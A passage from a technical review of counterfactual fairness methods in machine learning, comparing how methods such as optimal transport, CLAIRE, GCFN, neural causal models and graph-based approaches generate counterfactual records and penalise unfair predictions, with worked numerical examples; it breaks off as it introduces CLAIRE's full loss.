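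| Optimal transport | 0.95 and 0.32 | 0.6 |

De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2021), in *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*, propose using such pairings as counterfactuals when no causal model is available. They argue that optimal transport is practical to compute and faithful to the observed distributions, and that under some assumptions it gives the same counterfactuals as a causal model. The two agree, for example, when S is exogenous and shifts each feature by a fixed amount, because the optimal way to move a distribution onto a shifted copy of itself is to move everyone equally.

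Outside such cases, there is no particular reason to think a change of race or sex would have altered people's lives as little as possible. The choice of units can also change who corresponds to whom, because income counts for far more in the distance when it is recorded in pounds instead of thousands of pounds.

### Decisions made over time

Mapping features in sequence preserves their relationships, but the modeller must know the order. When records accumulate over time, their dates give much of that order. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) relies on this. In reinforcement learning, software learns a policy, a rule that chooses an action at each step based on the person's current state, to earn a high total reward.

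The motivating case is PowerED, a study of patients who take opioids for pain. Each week for 12 weeks, software chose between a short automated call, a longer automated one and a call from a counsellor, using information such as the patient's reported pain. Hispanic American patients often report fewer pain conditions, possibly for cultural reasons, so a policy that relied on these reports could give them fewer calls from counsellors.

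The mapping works forward through the weeks.

1. In the first week, find the rank of the person's state within their own group, and take the value at the same rank in the other group.
2. In each later week, find the rank of the person's state among people with the same S, the same previous state and the same previous action.
3. Take the value at that rank among people with the other S who had the same previous action, and whose previous state equals this person's counterfactual previous state.

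Suppose the state is X₀ = S + U₀ in the first week and X₁ = 0.5X₀ + S + (1 + S)U₁ in the second, where U₀ and U₁ are standard normal. A person with S = 0 has X₀ = 2 and X₁ = 1, and this second state is the median for people with S = 0 and X₀ = 2. With S = 1, their first state would have been 3. The median second state for people with S = 1 and X₀ = 3 is 2.5, which is the correct counterfactual. Ranking the second week's states while ignoring the first week would give about 3.3.

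Few people share the same history, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the ranks with quantile regression, which predicts the percentiles of one variable from others. They also map the rewards. The policy learns from an enlarged state that lists the person's estimated state under every value of S, and from an average of the rewards under every value. Apart from estimation error, these inputs do not depend on the person's group.

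The method assumes that S is exogenous and that each feature depends only on S, the previous state, the previous action and one background factor of its own. It therefore still assumes something about the causal graph, namely that features recorded in the same week do not influence one another. Each feature must also increase strictly with its background factor. Zhang and colleagues compare this condition to the one behind Chen and colleagues' marginal mapping, and show that it is weaker than the additive noise that an earlier method for sequential decisions required.

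### CLAIRE's autoencoder

Many records have no dates to order their features by. CLAIRE, the method in *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data*, generates the whole record at once with a variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder compresses a record into a probability distribution over a short list of numbers called an embedding, H. The software draws H from this distribution, and the decoder rebuilds the record from H.

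CLAIRE's encoder receives X and Y but not S. The decoder receives H and S, and rebuilds X and Y. The intention is for H to capture the background factors, so that changing S at the decoding stage acts like an intervention. The reconstruction loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_r = \mathbb{E}_{q(H \mid X, Y)}\big[-\log p(X, Y \mid H, S)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big[q(H \mid X, Y)\,\|\,p(H)\big].$$

Here q is the encoder's distribution over H, and p(X, Y | H, S) is the probability that the decoder assigns to the true record. The first term is large when the decoder rebuilds records badly. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q departs from a fixed reference distribution p(H), such as the standard normal. This term keeps the embeddings from scattering into regions that training never covers.

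With this loss alone, H could hold everything about X, including what S contributed, and the decoder could rebuild the record without using S. Changing S would then only produce a copy of the original record. CLAIRE therefore penalises dependence between H and S, and its two versions do this differently.

CLAIRE-M uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It relies on a similarity function, which is typically close to 1 for two nearby embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones. The squared MMD is the average similarity within the first group, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity between members of different groups. With a suitable similarity function, it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. CLAIRE-M minimises

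$$\mathcal{L}_r + \frac{\alpha}{N_p} \sum_{s \neq s'} \mathrm{MMD}\big(P(H \mid s),\, P(H \mid s')\big),$$

where N_p is the number of pairs of groups and α, which was 2 in the experiments, sets the weight of the penalty.

CLAIRE-A uses an adversary instead, a further network h that predicts S from the embedding. Its objective is

$$\min_{\Psi} \max_{h}\; \mathcal{L}_r + \frac{\alpha'}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{s} \mathbb{E}\big[\log P(h(H) = s)\big],$$

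where Ψ is the encoder, |𝒮| is the number of groups and the expectation for each s is over the people in that group. Training alternates between the two. One step adjusts the adversary to give the true S a higher probability, and the next adjusts the encoder to lower that probability while still allowing good reconstruction. Ideally the embedding ends up with no information about S that the adversary can use.

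Once the autoencoder is trained, generating a counterfactual record takes three steps:

1. Feed the person's X and Y to the encoder and draw 20 embeddings.
2. Decode each embedding with S set to the other value.
3. Average the 20 decoded records.

The software generates counterfactual records for every person and every value of S. Training then penalises the predictor for treating a record and its counterfactuals differently.

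This generator's only assumption about the causal structure is that no other variable causes S. The paper argues that an embedding independent of such an S cannot contain any of S's descendants. But the mirror model showed that a quantity can be independent of S and still change when S is changed. The paper acknowledges that counterfactual fairness is in principle impossible without any causal model, and describes the method as an initial exploration.

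Withholding S from the encoder can also produce incorrect counterfactuals. In the model X = S + U, a person with X = 0.5 has U = 0.5 if S is 0, but U = −0.5 if S is 1, so abduction (inferring U) requires S. Suppose two people have X = 0.5 and the same Y, but the first has S = 0 and the second has S = 1. The encoder gives them the same distribution over H, so when S is set to 1, the generator returns the same record for both, apart from random variation between draws. The correct values of X are 1.5 for the first person and 0.5, the actual value, for the second.

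If two groups cover the same range of records but with different frequencies, no embedding computed from X and Y can be independent of S and also let the decoder rebuild every record exactly. The embedding is therefore a compromise between these two goals that depends on α. The conflict should be smaller when a record has many features that together reveal S. The law-school data that CLAIRE uses has only two features besides race, so they probably don't reveal S that clearly.

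Averaging the decoded records can also distort them. In the pass/fail example from the first section, a person who failed with S = 0 would have had a one-half chance of passing with S = 1. Averaging an accurate decoder's outputs would give a value close to 0.5, which is neither a pass nor a fail. A predictor could give the same prediction for this averaged record as for the actual one, yet give different predictions for a pass and a fail. Counterfactual fairness concerns the distribution of predictions over both possible outcomes, which the averaged record does not capture.

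### GCFN's adversarial network

Ma and colleagues criticise methods that infer a hidden embedding because the data do not determine the embedding, and because it is hard to make it independent of S when there are many features. Their method, the Generative Counterfactual Fairness Network (GCFN), uses a single network to turn a person's actual features into counterfactual ones, without an embedding or a separate abduction step.

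The modeller first sorts the features into covariates C, which S does not influence, and mediators M, which S may influence. For job applications with gender as S, Ma and colleagues count age as a covariate, and education and work experience as mediators. The modeller doesn't need to know how the mediators affect one another. In the counterfactual record, the covariates stay the same and the mediators change.

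GCFN is a generative adversarial network, which trains two networks against each other. The generator receives C, S and M, and outputs two versions of the mediators, one for S = 0 and one for S = 1. One of these corresponds to the person's actual group, and a reconstruction term trains the generator to match the real mediators there. The software then replaces that version with the real mediators and passes the pair, along with C, to the other network, the discriminator. The discriminator estimates which of the two versions is real, which amounts to estimating the person's S. The objective is

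$$\min_G \max_D\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log D(C, \tilde{G})_S\big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert M - G(C, S, M)_S \rVert^2\big],$$

where G̃ is the pair after the replacement, and the subscript S picks out the entry for the person's actual group.

For example, let M = S + U. If the generator adds 1 to M for people with S = 0, a person with M = 0.5 gets the pair (0.5, 1.5). If it subtracts 1 for people with S = 1, a person with M = 1.5 gets the same pair. The pairs then have the same distribution in both groups, so the discriminator can do no better than guess S from the group sizes. If the generator copied the real mediator instead, both numbers in a pair would average 0 for one group and 1 for the other, and the discriminator could use that difference to tell the groups apart.

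The discriminator also fails to detect the mirrored pairing, because a person with M = 0.5 gets the pair (0.5, 0.5) in either group. In case one generator learns the wrong pairing, Ma and colleagues train ten and penalise the predictor according to whichever makes it look most unfair. This helps only if at least one of the ten is right. Nothing in their loss makes the generators differ, so all ten could learn the same wrong pairing. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman, by contrast, explicitly train their second generator to disagree with the first.

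The proof that a generator learns one of the two pairings covers only a single continuous mediator. Ma and colleagues' test on the Adult income data has five mediators (marital status, education level, occupation, hours worked per week and type of employer). Most of these are categories with no natural ranking, so the proof does not apply, and the generator could learn some other pairing.

### Neural causal models

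A neural causal model needs the causal graph because it has a separate neural network for each observed variable, which takes that variable's direct causes and random noise representing the background factors as input. *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models* (Kher et al., 2025) uses one network to produce X from S and noise. A second network performs abduction, which means it takes a person's X and S and draws noise values that could have produced them. Feeding these values to the first network with a different S gives the counterfactual.

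Unlike CLAIRE's encoder, the abduction network receives S. It can also return a spread of values for U, so the method doesn't require U to be exactly recoverable from the record.

Training combines up to four losses, the first three of which compare distributions using MMD. The first makes the generated X match the real X among people with the same S. The second compares the combinations of X, S and noise produced by drawing the noise and generating X from it with those produced by inferring the noise from a real record. The two should have the same distribution.

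The third loss compares the distributions of counterfactual and real records. Under exogeneity, the records generated by setting everyone's S to 1 should be distributed like the real records with S = 1. Perfect networks would satisfy this condition automatically, but errors in abduction can cause a mismatch. Kher and colleagues criticise CLAIRE for having no such safeguard.

The fourth loss is optional and keeps each counterfactual close to the person's original record. Kher and colleagues include it for cases where the data and graph do not determine the counterfactuals. It has the same motivation as optimal transport. Everyone moves by 1 in the shift model, while people move by about 1.8 on average in the mirror model, so the loss favours the shift model even if the mirror model is true. Too much weight on the loss also makes the effect of S look smaller than it is, because the loss is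 lowest when the record does not change.

Kher and colleagues say their method can use any causal graph, but the graph in their experiments treats all of X as a single block that S and U influence. In their crime dataset, this block has 121 features. This coarse graph assumes little more than that S is exogenous, and the rotation argument from the previous section still applies, so the fourth loss determines which of the remaining candidates is chosen. A detailed graph of the 121 features would narrow the choice further, but modellers usually lack that knowledge.

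### Searching for real people

Another option is to find a similar real person in the other group. In *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, Popoola and Sheppard (2025) do this for credit decisions. They reject changing only S because features such as postcode are correlated with race, so the altered record may describe a combination that rarely occurs in the population.

The method divides the training data into four sets, by S and by outcome. For each applicant, it searches the set with the other S and the same outcome for the person with the most similar financial features, such as income, credit score and debt relative to income. Before matching, it rescales these features so that none dominates because of its units. The modeller can also set a maximum distance beyond which the method rejects a match. The match's whole record serves as the counterfactual, so the postcode and other unmatched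 features also come from a real person.

Popoola and Sheppard write, "We do not claim causal counterfactual validity." The example of Bob and the tax authority shows why they are right to be cautious. Matching on income would pair Bob with an immigrant who also earns 0.9 but had to overcome a disadvantage to do so. Bob himself would have earned only 0.7 as an immigrant.

GCFN would treat income as a mediator and let it change with S, while Popoola and Sheppard hold it fixed because they consider it a legitimate basis for lending. A modeller who matches on income in effect allows lenders to act on group differences in income, even if discrimination caused them. Matching on income may suit a lender that wants to check whether it treats similar applicants alike, but that is a different criterion from counterfactual fairness.

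Requiring the same outcome has a similar effect. If S influences income and income influences repayment, an applicant who defaulted might have repaid had their S been different, but the method excludes counterparts who repaid. Lenders also observe repayment only for the applicants they approve, as Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge.

### People connected in a network

In network data, such as a social network, each record is a node linked to other nodes, and a person's prediction may depend on their contacts. Changing a person's S can affect their links as well as their features. The prediction can also depend on other people's S. For example, a bank that uses social connections might reject an applicant because of their friends' race.

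Ma, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Fair Node Representations with Graph Counterfactual Fairness*, developed GEAR for this setting. Four of the six authors later wrote the CLAIRE paper, and the two generators are similar. GEAR works in four stages:

1. Score how important each node is to each other node with personalised PageRank, a variant of Google's original method for ranking web pages. For each person, keep a small subnetwork of the 20 most important nodes, including the person.
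2. Train a variational autoencoder that gives each node in the subnetwork an embedding, and rebuilds both the features and the links from the embeddings and everyone's S.
3. Train an adversary that uses the embeddings to predict the average S in the subnetwork, to within one of four ranges. The autoencoder's training penalises embeddings that make this prediction easy.
4. Decode the embeddings with some values of S changed. One kind of counterfactual changes only the central person's S, and the other randomly resets the S of their neighbours.

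The adversary predicts an average of S and has access to all the embeddings in the subnetwork. If each embedding revealed its own node's S, the adversary could compute the average, so the penalty also discourages embeddings from revealing their own node's S. A node's features in GEAR include its S, so the encoder receives S as input, unlike CLAIRE's.

GEAR assumes that S is exogenous, that S may influence features, links and outcomes, and that people depend little on anyone outside their subnetwork. It does not require knowledge of which features S influences. Like CLAIRE, it relies on the embeddings being independent of S, so the mirror problem applies to it too.

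*Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing* (Wo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorts methods for network data into generation, modelling and searching. Generation, used by NIFTY, flips a node's S and leaves the rest of its record essentially unchanged, which assumes that S affects nothing else. Modelling, used by GEAR, works out how features and links would change with S. Searching, used by CAF, finds an existing node with a different S. Wo and colleagues prefer searching because the nodes it finds are real, but a real node is not necessarily the right counterfactual, as Bob's case shows.

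For each person in a network, Fair-ICD finds the person with the most similar features but a different value of the sensitive attribute S. It then uses these matches to rewire the network. If a person is linked to someone with the same S, Fair-ICD replaces that link with one to the neighbour's match. It leaves links between people with different S unchanged.

In a social network of 66,569 people, with region as the sensitive attribute, rewiring raised the average number of neighbours in the other region from 0.73 to 8.13, out of about 16.5 in total. The number of people with no such neighbours fell from 46,134 to 8,183. Rewiring may stop a predictor from inferring people's region from their contacts, but it does not estimate what any person's own features would have been had they come from the other region.

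## How does the training loss make predictions fair?

Some methods add a consistency penalty, a loss term that grows when the predictor treats a record and its counterfactual differently. Others put the counterfactual records into the training data and train as usual. Either way, the modeller normally trains the generator first and then leaves it unchanged.

A small test case from *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) makes the options easy to compare. Without its random noise, the test case is X = S + U and Y = X + U, so Y = S + 2U. Suppose U is standard normal and half the people have S = 1. The most accurate predictor is then 2X − S, which equals Y exactly. Changing a person's S from 0 to 1 raises this prediction by 1, so the total effect of S is 1. The most accurate fair predictor is 2(X − S) + 0.5, which replaces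 each person's own S with the average and has a mean squared error of 0.25.

### Penalising differences in predictions

The most direct penalty compares the two predictions. *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* compares CLAIRE with a method that the paper calls CFP-O, after a 2017 proposal by Chris Russell and colleagues. The predictor takes both X and S, and training minimises

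$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big|f(X, S) - f(X', S')\big|,$$

where X′ and S′ are the counterfactual features and sensitive attribute, and 𝓛_pred is the ordinary prediction error. The penalty is the total effect itself, and the weight λ sets its importance relative to accuracy.

GCFN squares the difference instead of taking its absolute value. It also leaves S out of the predictor's inputs, so the predictor uses only the covariates C and the mediators M (the features that S may influence). With M̂′ for the generated mediators, the penalty is

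$$\mathcal{R} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(f(C, M) - f(C, \hat{M}')\big)^2\Big].$$

In the test case, a squared penalty on the difference between the predictions for a person and their counterfactual never makes them exactly equal, however large its weight λ. The most accurate predictions for the two differ by 1. The squared penalty reduces this difference to 1/(1 + 4λ), which is 0.33 at λ = 0.5 and 0.05 at λ = 5. An absolute penalty reduces it to 1 − 2λ, which reaches zero at λ = 0.5. The squared penalty gets flatter as the difference shrinks, so its effect weakens, while the absolute penalty keeps the same slope until the two predictions are equal.

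Another objection, from Kher and colleagues, is that squared errors compare only the averages of two distributions, so two normal distributions with the same mean and different variances would look identical. This is a problem if the penalty averages the counterfactual predictions before comparing them with the actual prediction. In the pass/fail example from the first section, a person with S = 0 who failed a test would have had a one-half chance of passing with S = 1. Suppose the predictor gives 0.5 to this person, 0.8 to someone with S = 1 who passed and 0.2 to someone with S = 1 who failed. The average counterfactual prediction is 0.5, so a penalty on the difference in averages is zero, even though this person's prediction would have changed to either 0.8 or 0.2. A penalty that squares the difference for each possible outcome and then averages is 0.09. GCFN's generator returns one counterfactual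 per person, so the objection does not apply to its penalty.

Kher and colleagues replace the squared difference with a squared MMD between two sets of predictions for the same person, one for the actual world and one for the counterfactual world. They also regenerate the person's actual record by inferring U and running the model forward with S unchanged. A correct model would return the original record every time, so any spread in the regenerated records comes from errors in inferring U. A predictor can satisfy this penalty on the regenerated records and still make a different prediction for the real one.

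### Penalising differences in representations

CLAIRE applies its penalty one step earlier. Its predictor has two parts: a network Φ that turns the features into a representation (a list of 10 numbers), and a network g that turns the representation into a prediction. The penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_c = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}| - 1} \sum_{s' \neq s} d\big(\Phi(X), \Phi(X'_{s'})\big),$$

where X′ₛ′ is the generated record for S = s′, |𝒮| is the number of groups and d is a measure of distance. The full loss adds β times this penalty to the prediction error and to a second penalty, on differences between groups in how well the predictor fits.

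If a person and their counterfactual have identical representations, every g gives them identical predictions. This is useful for a lender that wants to predict several outcomes from one representation. Requiring identical representations need not make predictions less accurate than requiring only identical predictions, because Φ could in principle output the fair prediction itself.

However, the choice of d weakens the guarantee. CLAIRE uses cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two representations, treated as arrows from the origin. It compares their directions and ignores their lengths. If a person's representation is (1, 1) and their counterfactual's is (2, 2), the cosine distance is zero, but a g that adds the two numbers predicts 2 for one and 4 for the other. If the representation is a single positive number, the penalty is always zero and has no effect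 on training.

Kher and colleagues also object that nobody has shown that this penalty makes the predictions themselves fair, and the example supports their objection. Euclidean distance, which does depend on length, would fix this problem, as would a penalty on the predictions. CLAIRE's algorithm already computes a prediction for every counterfactual record, but the paper's final loss does not use these predictions.

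### Leaving S out of the predictor

Including S in a predictor can make it fairer, as the car insurance example showed, but Ma and colleagues leave S out of GCFN's predictor, arguing that including it "could only make the predictive model unfairer". With a consistency penalty in the loss, leaving S out can also greatly reduce accuracy.

In the test case, X = S + U, so a person with S = 0 and X = x has a counterfactual with X = x + 1. If the predictor takes X alone, exact fairness requires

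$$f(x) = f(x + 1) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

A function that only rises or only falls can satisfy this condition only if it is constant. The remaining functions repeat with period 1, so they depend only on the part of X after the decimal point. That part carries almost no information about U, and the best prediction of Y from it is always within a ten-millionth of the overall average. A predictor that also takes S can compute U as X − S and use it freely.

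The table shows what happens in the test case as the weight on a squared penalty rises, for linear predictors with and without S.

| Weight λ | Total effect with S | Squared error with S | Total effect without S | Squared error without S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 2.79 |
| Very large | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

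Without S, the predictor is less fair and less accurate at every finite weight. At the largest weights it predicts the same value for everyone, and its error equals the variance of Y, 4.25.

Leaving S out reduces accuracy less if the other features reveal S, because the predictor can then infer S from them. The mediator in Ma and colleagues' fully synthetic dataset has very little noise. If S shifts the mediator by much more than that noise, people with the same covariates but different S have mediator values that hardly overlap, and leaving S out barely reduces accuracy. Such a dataset cannot show how much accuracy would be lost by leaving S out elsewhere.

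Adding S to GCFN's predictor would be easy. The penalty would then compare f(C, M, S) with f(C, M̂′, S′), as CFP-O does.

It isn't clear whether CLAIRE computes the representation from X alone or from both X and S. The description of the method and the algorithm use Φ(X), but the definition of the prediction loss uses Φ(X, S). The difference matters for the law-school data, which has only two features besides race. If Φ takes only these two, a strong penalty would remove much of their predictive value, as in the last row of the table.

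### Training on the counterfactual records

Zhou and colleagues propose a loss with no penalty at all, which they call counterfactual risk minimisation. For each real record (X, S, Y), the modeller adds a generated record (X′, S′, Y) and minimises the ordinary error on both:

$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X, S), Y) + \ell(f(X', S'), Y)\big],$$

where ℓ is the error on a single prediction. The generated record has the counterfactual features and the counterfactual S, but keeps the factual label, meaning the outcome that the real person had.

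Giving a generated record the factual label looks like a mistake. In the test case, Ann has S = 0, X = 0.5 and Y = 1, and Beth has S = 1, X = 1.5 and Y = 2. Both have U = 0.5, so each has the features that the other would have had with a different S. If Ann's S had been 1, her outcome would have been 2, but her generated record has the label 1.

This wrong label makes the predictor fair. Ann's generated record has the same X and S as Beth's real one, and Beth's generated record has the same X and S as Ann's real one. The training data therefore contains the combination S = 0, X = 0.5 twice, with the label 1 from Ann's real record and the label 2 from Beth's generated one. It also contains S = 1, X = 1.5 once with each label. Training with squared error makes the model predict the average label for each combination, which is 1.5 for both. The best fair predictor, 2(X − S) + 0.5, also gives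 1.5 for both.

Suppose the generated records have their counterfactual labels instead. Ann's copy has the label 2, the same as Beth's real record, and Beth's copy has the label 1, the same as Ann's. The new dataset contains each original record twice, so training on it still gives 2X − S, with a total effect of 1. More generally, when S is exogenous and the counterfactuals are correct, the generated records with S = 1 have the same distribution as the real records with S = 1. Adding them changes only the relative sizes of the groups, so even perfect counterfactual data with perfect labels would not make the predictions fairer.

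A consistency penalty needs no label for the generated record, because it compares only predictions or representations. GCFN does not generate an outcome, and CLAIRE generates one but leaves it out of the final loss. CLAIRE computes its prediction error on real records only, so the counterfactual records affect its predictor only through the cosine penalty. If that penalty misses a difference in vector length, no other term in the loss uses the generated records to correct it.

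Training on CLAIRE's generated labels as well as the factual ones, with a strong penalty, would shift the predictions whenever the groups differ in size. Suppose there are nine people like Ann for every one like Beth. With factual labels, the common prediction is 1.1, the average of the real outcomes, and the mean squared error on real people is 0.09. With counterfactual labels added, each person appears once with the outcome 1 and once with the outcome 2, so the common prediction is 1.5 and the error rises to 0.25. The counterfactual labels in effect train the predictor for an imaginary population with groups of equal size. When S has no influence on the outcome, as in the car insurance example, the two kinds of label are the same.

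Zhou and colleagues prove that, among fair predictors, the one that minimises the loss on the enlarged data also minimises the loss on the original data. Their proof assumes that S is independent of U, that U can be recovered from X and S, and that the counterfactuals are correct. The same algebra shows that a flexible predictor that takes S as input is fair when it minimises the loss on the enlarged data, even without a fairness constraint, as with Ann and Beth. The method reduces unfairness much less when the predictor doesn't take S as input. For example, a linear predictor of Y from X alone has a total effect of 1.6 when trained on the enlarged data, against 1.8 when trained on the original data.

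The formula in the paper's main text pairs the counterfactual features with the person's original S, while the proof and the experiments pair them with the counterfactual S. This difference matters when implementing the method. In the test case, a linear predictor trained with the main-text formula would have a total effect of 2.6, which is worse than with ordinary training.

Zhou and colleagues do not rely on this training alone, because estimated counterfactuals contain errors. Their full method also generates a counterfactual when it makes a prediction and averages the predictions for the original and counterfactual records. The enlarged training data is also meant to prepare the predictor for generated records, which may look unlike any real ones. A predictor trained only on real records may do badly on them.

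### The worst case over ten generators

GCFN's protection against a generator that has learned the wrong pairing uses ten generators, G₁ to G₁₀. The predictor's training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda \max_{j} \mathcal{R}(f, G_j).$$

Here 𝓡(f, Gⱼ) is the squared penalty computed with the counterfactuals from generator j. For each batch of training records, the software computes all ten penalties and uses the largest.

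Using ten generators cannot help if they all learn the same wrong pairing, as the last section noted. If they learn different pairings, the combined fairness requirements can limit how the predictor uses X. Suppose some generators learn the shift pairing (same rank) and others the mirror pairing (opposite rank), and the predictor takes S as input. Exact fairness under the shift pairing requires the same prediction for S = 0, X = 0.5 and S = 1, X = 1.5. Under the mirror pairing, S = 0, X = 0.5 must also match S = 1, X = 0.5, which the shift pairing matches to S = 0, X = −0.5. All four inputs must therefore get the same prediction, so the predictor cannot distinguish X = 0.5 from X = −0.5 when S = 0.

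So two people in the same group, with X = 0.5 and X = −0.5, must have the same prediction. The predictor can use the distance of U from zero but not its sign. In the test case, Y depends on 2U, so the distance doesn't help and the best remaining predictor is a constant. The maximum protects against an error in the pairing by discarding the information that the pairing concerns. A smaller weight keeps more of this information but gives less protection.

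The maximum is also taken over the generators' average penalties for a batch, rather than separately for each person. Only the generator with the largest average contributes to the penalty for that batch, even if another generator gives a larger penalty for some people in it.

### What GCFN's bound covers

Ma and colleagues offer a guarantee that links the penalty to true unfairness. Suppose the prediction can change by at most K for each unit of change in the mediators. This smoothness constant, or Lipschitz constant, is small for a predictor that responds gently to its inputs. Their bound is

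$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(f(C, M) - f(C, M')\big)^2\Big] \le K\, \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert M' - \hat{M}' \rVert^2\big] + \max_G \mathcal{R}(f, G),$$

where M′ is the true counterfactual and M̂′ the generated one. The left side is the true unfairness. The first term on the right is the generator's error times the smoothness constant, and the second is the penalty that training minimises.

The training loss penalizes the difference between the predictions for a person's actual record and their generated counterfactual record. Because the predictor is smooth, its predictions for the generated and true counterfactual records are also similar if the records are close. The difference between a person's prediction and their true counterfactual prediction is at most the sum of these two differences.

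The proof contains a slip, because it adds squares where it should add the differences themselves. If K = 1, the penalty allows a difference of 0.1 and the generator's error adds another 0.1, the total can be 0.2, whose square is 0.04. The bound as printed gives 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. A correct version uses square roots:

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(C, M) - f(C, M'))^2\big]} \le K \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert M' - \hat{M}' \rVert^2\big]} + \sqrt{\max_G \mathcal{R}(f, G)}.$$

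The correction leaves the main conclusion intact: if the generator's error and the penalty are both zero, the predictor is fair.

The generator's error is a problem because nobody can measure it without the true counterfactuals. Ma and colleagues argue that the error vanishes because one of the possible generators must be right. Their argument relies on their proof about the two possible pairings, with all its conditions, including a single continuous mediator. It also assumes perfectly trained generators and a maximum over every such generator instead of ten. If the mirror model is true and all ten learn the shift pairing, the root-mean-square error is 2, and further training does not reduce it. With K = 0.1 and a penalty of zero, the bound would still allow a typical unfairness of 0.2.

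A modeller can limit K directly by using spectral normalisation in GCFN's predictor. This technique restricts how much each layer of the network can stretch the distance between two inputs. A small K makes the predictor less sensitive to errors in the counterfactuals, but also less responsive to real differences between people.

The bound also concerns an average. If 1 per cent of people face a difference of 0.5 between their two predictions and everyone else faces none, the mean square is 0.0025, or a typical difference of 0.05. That would look acceptable for the population even though a small group fares badly. Zhou and colleagues instead bound the total effect using the largest error for any person. If every generated record is within ε of the true one, the total effect of their averaging method is at most Lε, where L is the predictor's smoothness constant. No penalty term is needed because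 averaging would make the predictions exactly fair if the counterfactuals were right. But a limit on the worst error is harder to justify than a limit on the average one.

### Choosing the weight

The weight on a fairness penalty reflects how much accuracy the modeller will give up for fairness, so it cannot be determined from the data. *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* sets CLAIRE's weight β to 5. In a test on the law-school data with β from 0.01 to 100, larger values gave fairer predictions and larger errors, as expected.

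The same value of β does not work equally across datasets, because cosine distance always lies between 0 and 2 while the squared error depends on the units of the outcome. Multiplying every grade by ten would multiply the error by 100, so the same β would give the penalty a hundredth of its previous weight relative to the error. In regression, a squared penalty on predictions avoids this problem because it scales with the error.

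Ma and colleagues tried values of 0.1, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 for GCFN's weight λ and chose 0.5. They compared these values using a utility score equal to accuracy minus γ times the mean squared difference between actual and counterfactual predictions, with γ between 0.1 and 1. This score still requires a choice of γ, though γ is easier to interpret than λ. The whole range of γ gives fairness little weight. Removing a typical difference of 0.1 in predicted probability, whose square is 0.01, raises the score by the same amount as one extra percentage point of accuracy at γ = 1, and a tenth of a point at γ = 0.1.

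A weight of 0.5 can also leave a lot of unfairness. GCFN measures prediction error with cross-entropy, which is large when the predictor gives a low probability to the actual outcome. Suppose the two groups are the same size, the features reveal S, and the most accurate probabilities for a person and their counterfactual are 0.7 and 0.3. Training with λ = 0.5 moves them to about 0.6 and 0.4, which closes only half the gap.

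Another limitation of the utility score is that a lender can't compute the true counterfactuals, as Ma and colleagues could on simulated data. The lender would have to tune the weight with generated ones, without knowing how much unfairness the generator's errors add.

Kher and colleagues compare methods by training each one at several weights, plotting accuracy against unfairness, and comparing the areas under the curves. This is a sound way to rank methods if the curves cover the same range, but a lender still needs one predictor. The lender could reasonably decide how large a total effect to tolerate, then use the smallest weight that keeps the effect within that limit on records kept out of training.

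Zhou and colleagues also adjust the trade-off without retraining, by mixing the predictions of a fair predictor with those of an ordinary one in any proportion. In the test case, an equal mixture of 2(X − S) + 0.5 and 2X − S has a total effect of 0.5 and a squared error of 0.06. A squared penalty with λ = 0.25 produces the same predictor.

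## Does an added invariance penalty make the predictor fairer?

Besides the consistency penalty, CLAIRE's loss includes an invariance penalty, which grows when the best predictor on a representation differs between groups. It is meant to remove features that correlate with the outcome without causing it, such as the car in the salary example. But when groups have different average outcomes, the penalty's aim conflicts with counterfactual fairness, and the penalty can fail to remove even the car.

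### Invariant risk minimisation

The penalty comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), which concerns predictors that must keep working in new conditions. In one of its examples, a classifier learns to distinguish cows from camels using photographs that mostly show cows on grass and camels in deserts. The classifier relies on the background, so it fails when a cow stands on a beach.

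The method needs data from several environments, such as different places or times. The link between an animal's shape and its label should be the same everywhere, while the link between background and label varies. Training therefore looks for a representation Φ on which one predictor is the best possible in every environment at once. For squared error, this means that

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \Phi(X) = z, e] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \Phi(X) = z, e']$$

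for any two environments e and e′ and any z that occurs in both.

Suppose X₁ has variance σ², Y is X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Regressing Y on X₁ gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments. Regressing Y on X₁ and X₂ puts a weight of 0.91 on X₂ in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. The method keeps X₁ and drops X₂ because Y has a stable relation to its cause, X₁.

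Searching for such a representation directly is hard, so Arjovsky and colleagues use a simpler test. They multiply the predictions by a number w and take the derivative of each environment's error with respect to w at w = 1. If the derivative is not zero, rescaling the predictions would reduce the error, so the predictor is not optimal for that environment. The penalty is the square of this derivative.

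In their main test, the colour of a handwritten digit matched its label 80 or 90 per cent of the time in the training data but only 10 per cent of the time in the test data. Its shape matched the label 75 per cent of the time in both. A model trained in the ordinary way was 87 per cent accurate on the training data and 17 per cent accurate on the test data. With the penalty, accuracy was 71 per cent on the training data and 67 per cent on the test data.

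### CLAIRE's full loss

Arjovsky and colleagues suggested that demographic groups could serve as environments, and CLAIRE uses them this way. *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* assumes that if a variable directly causes Y, the distribution of Y given that variable is the same in every group. For variables that do not cause Y, the distribution may differ. The full loss is

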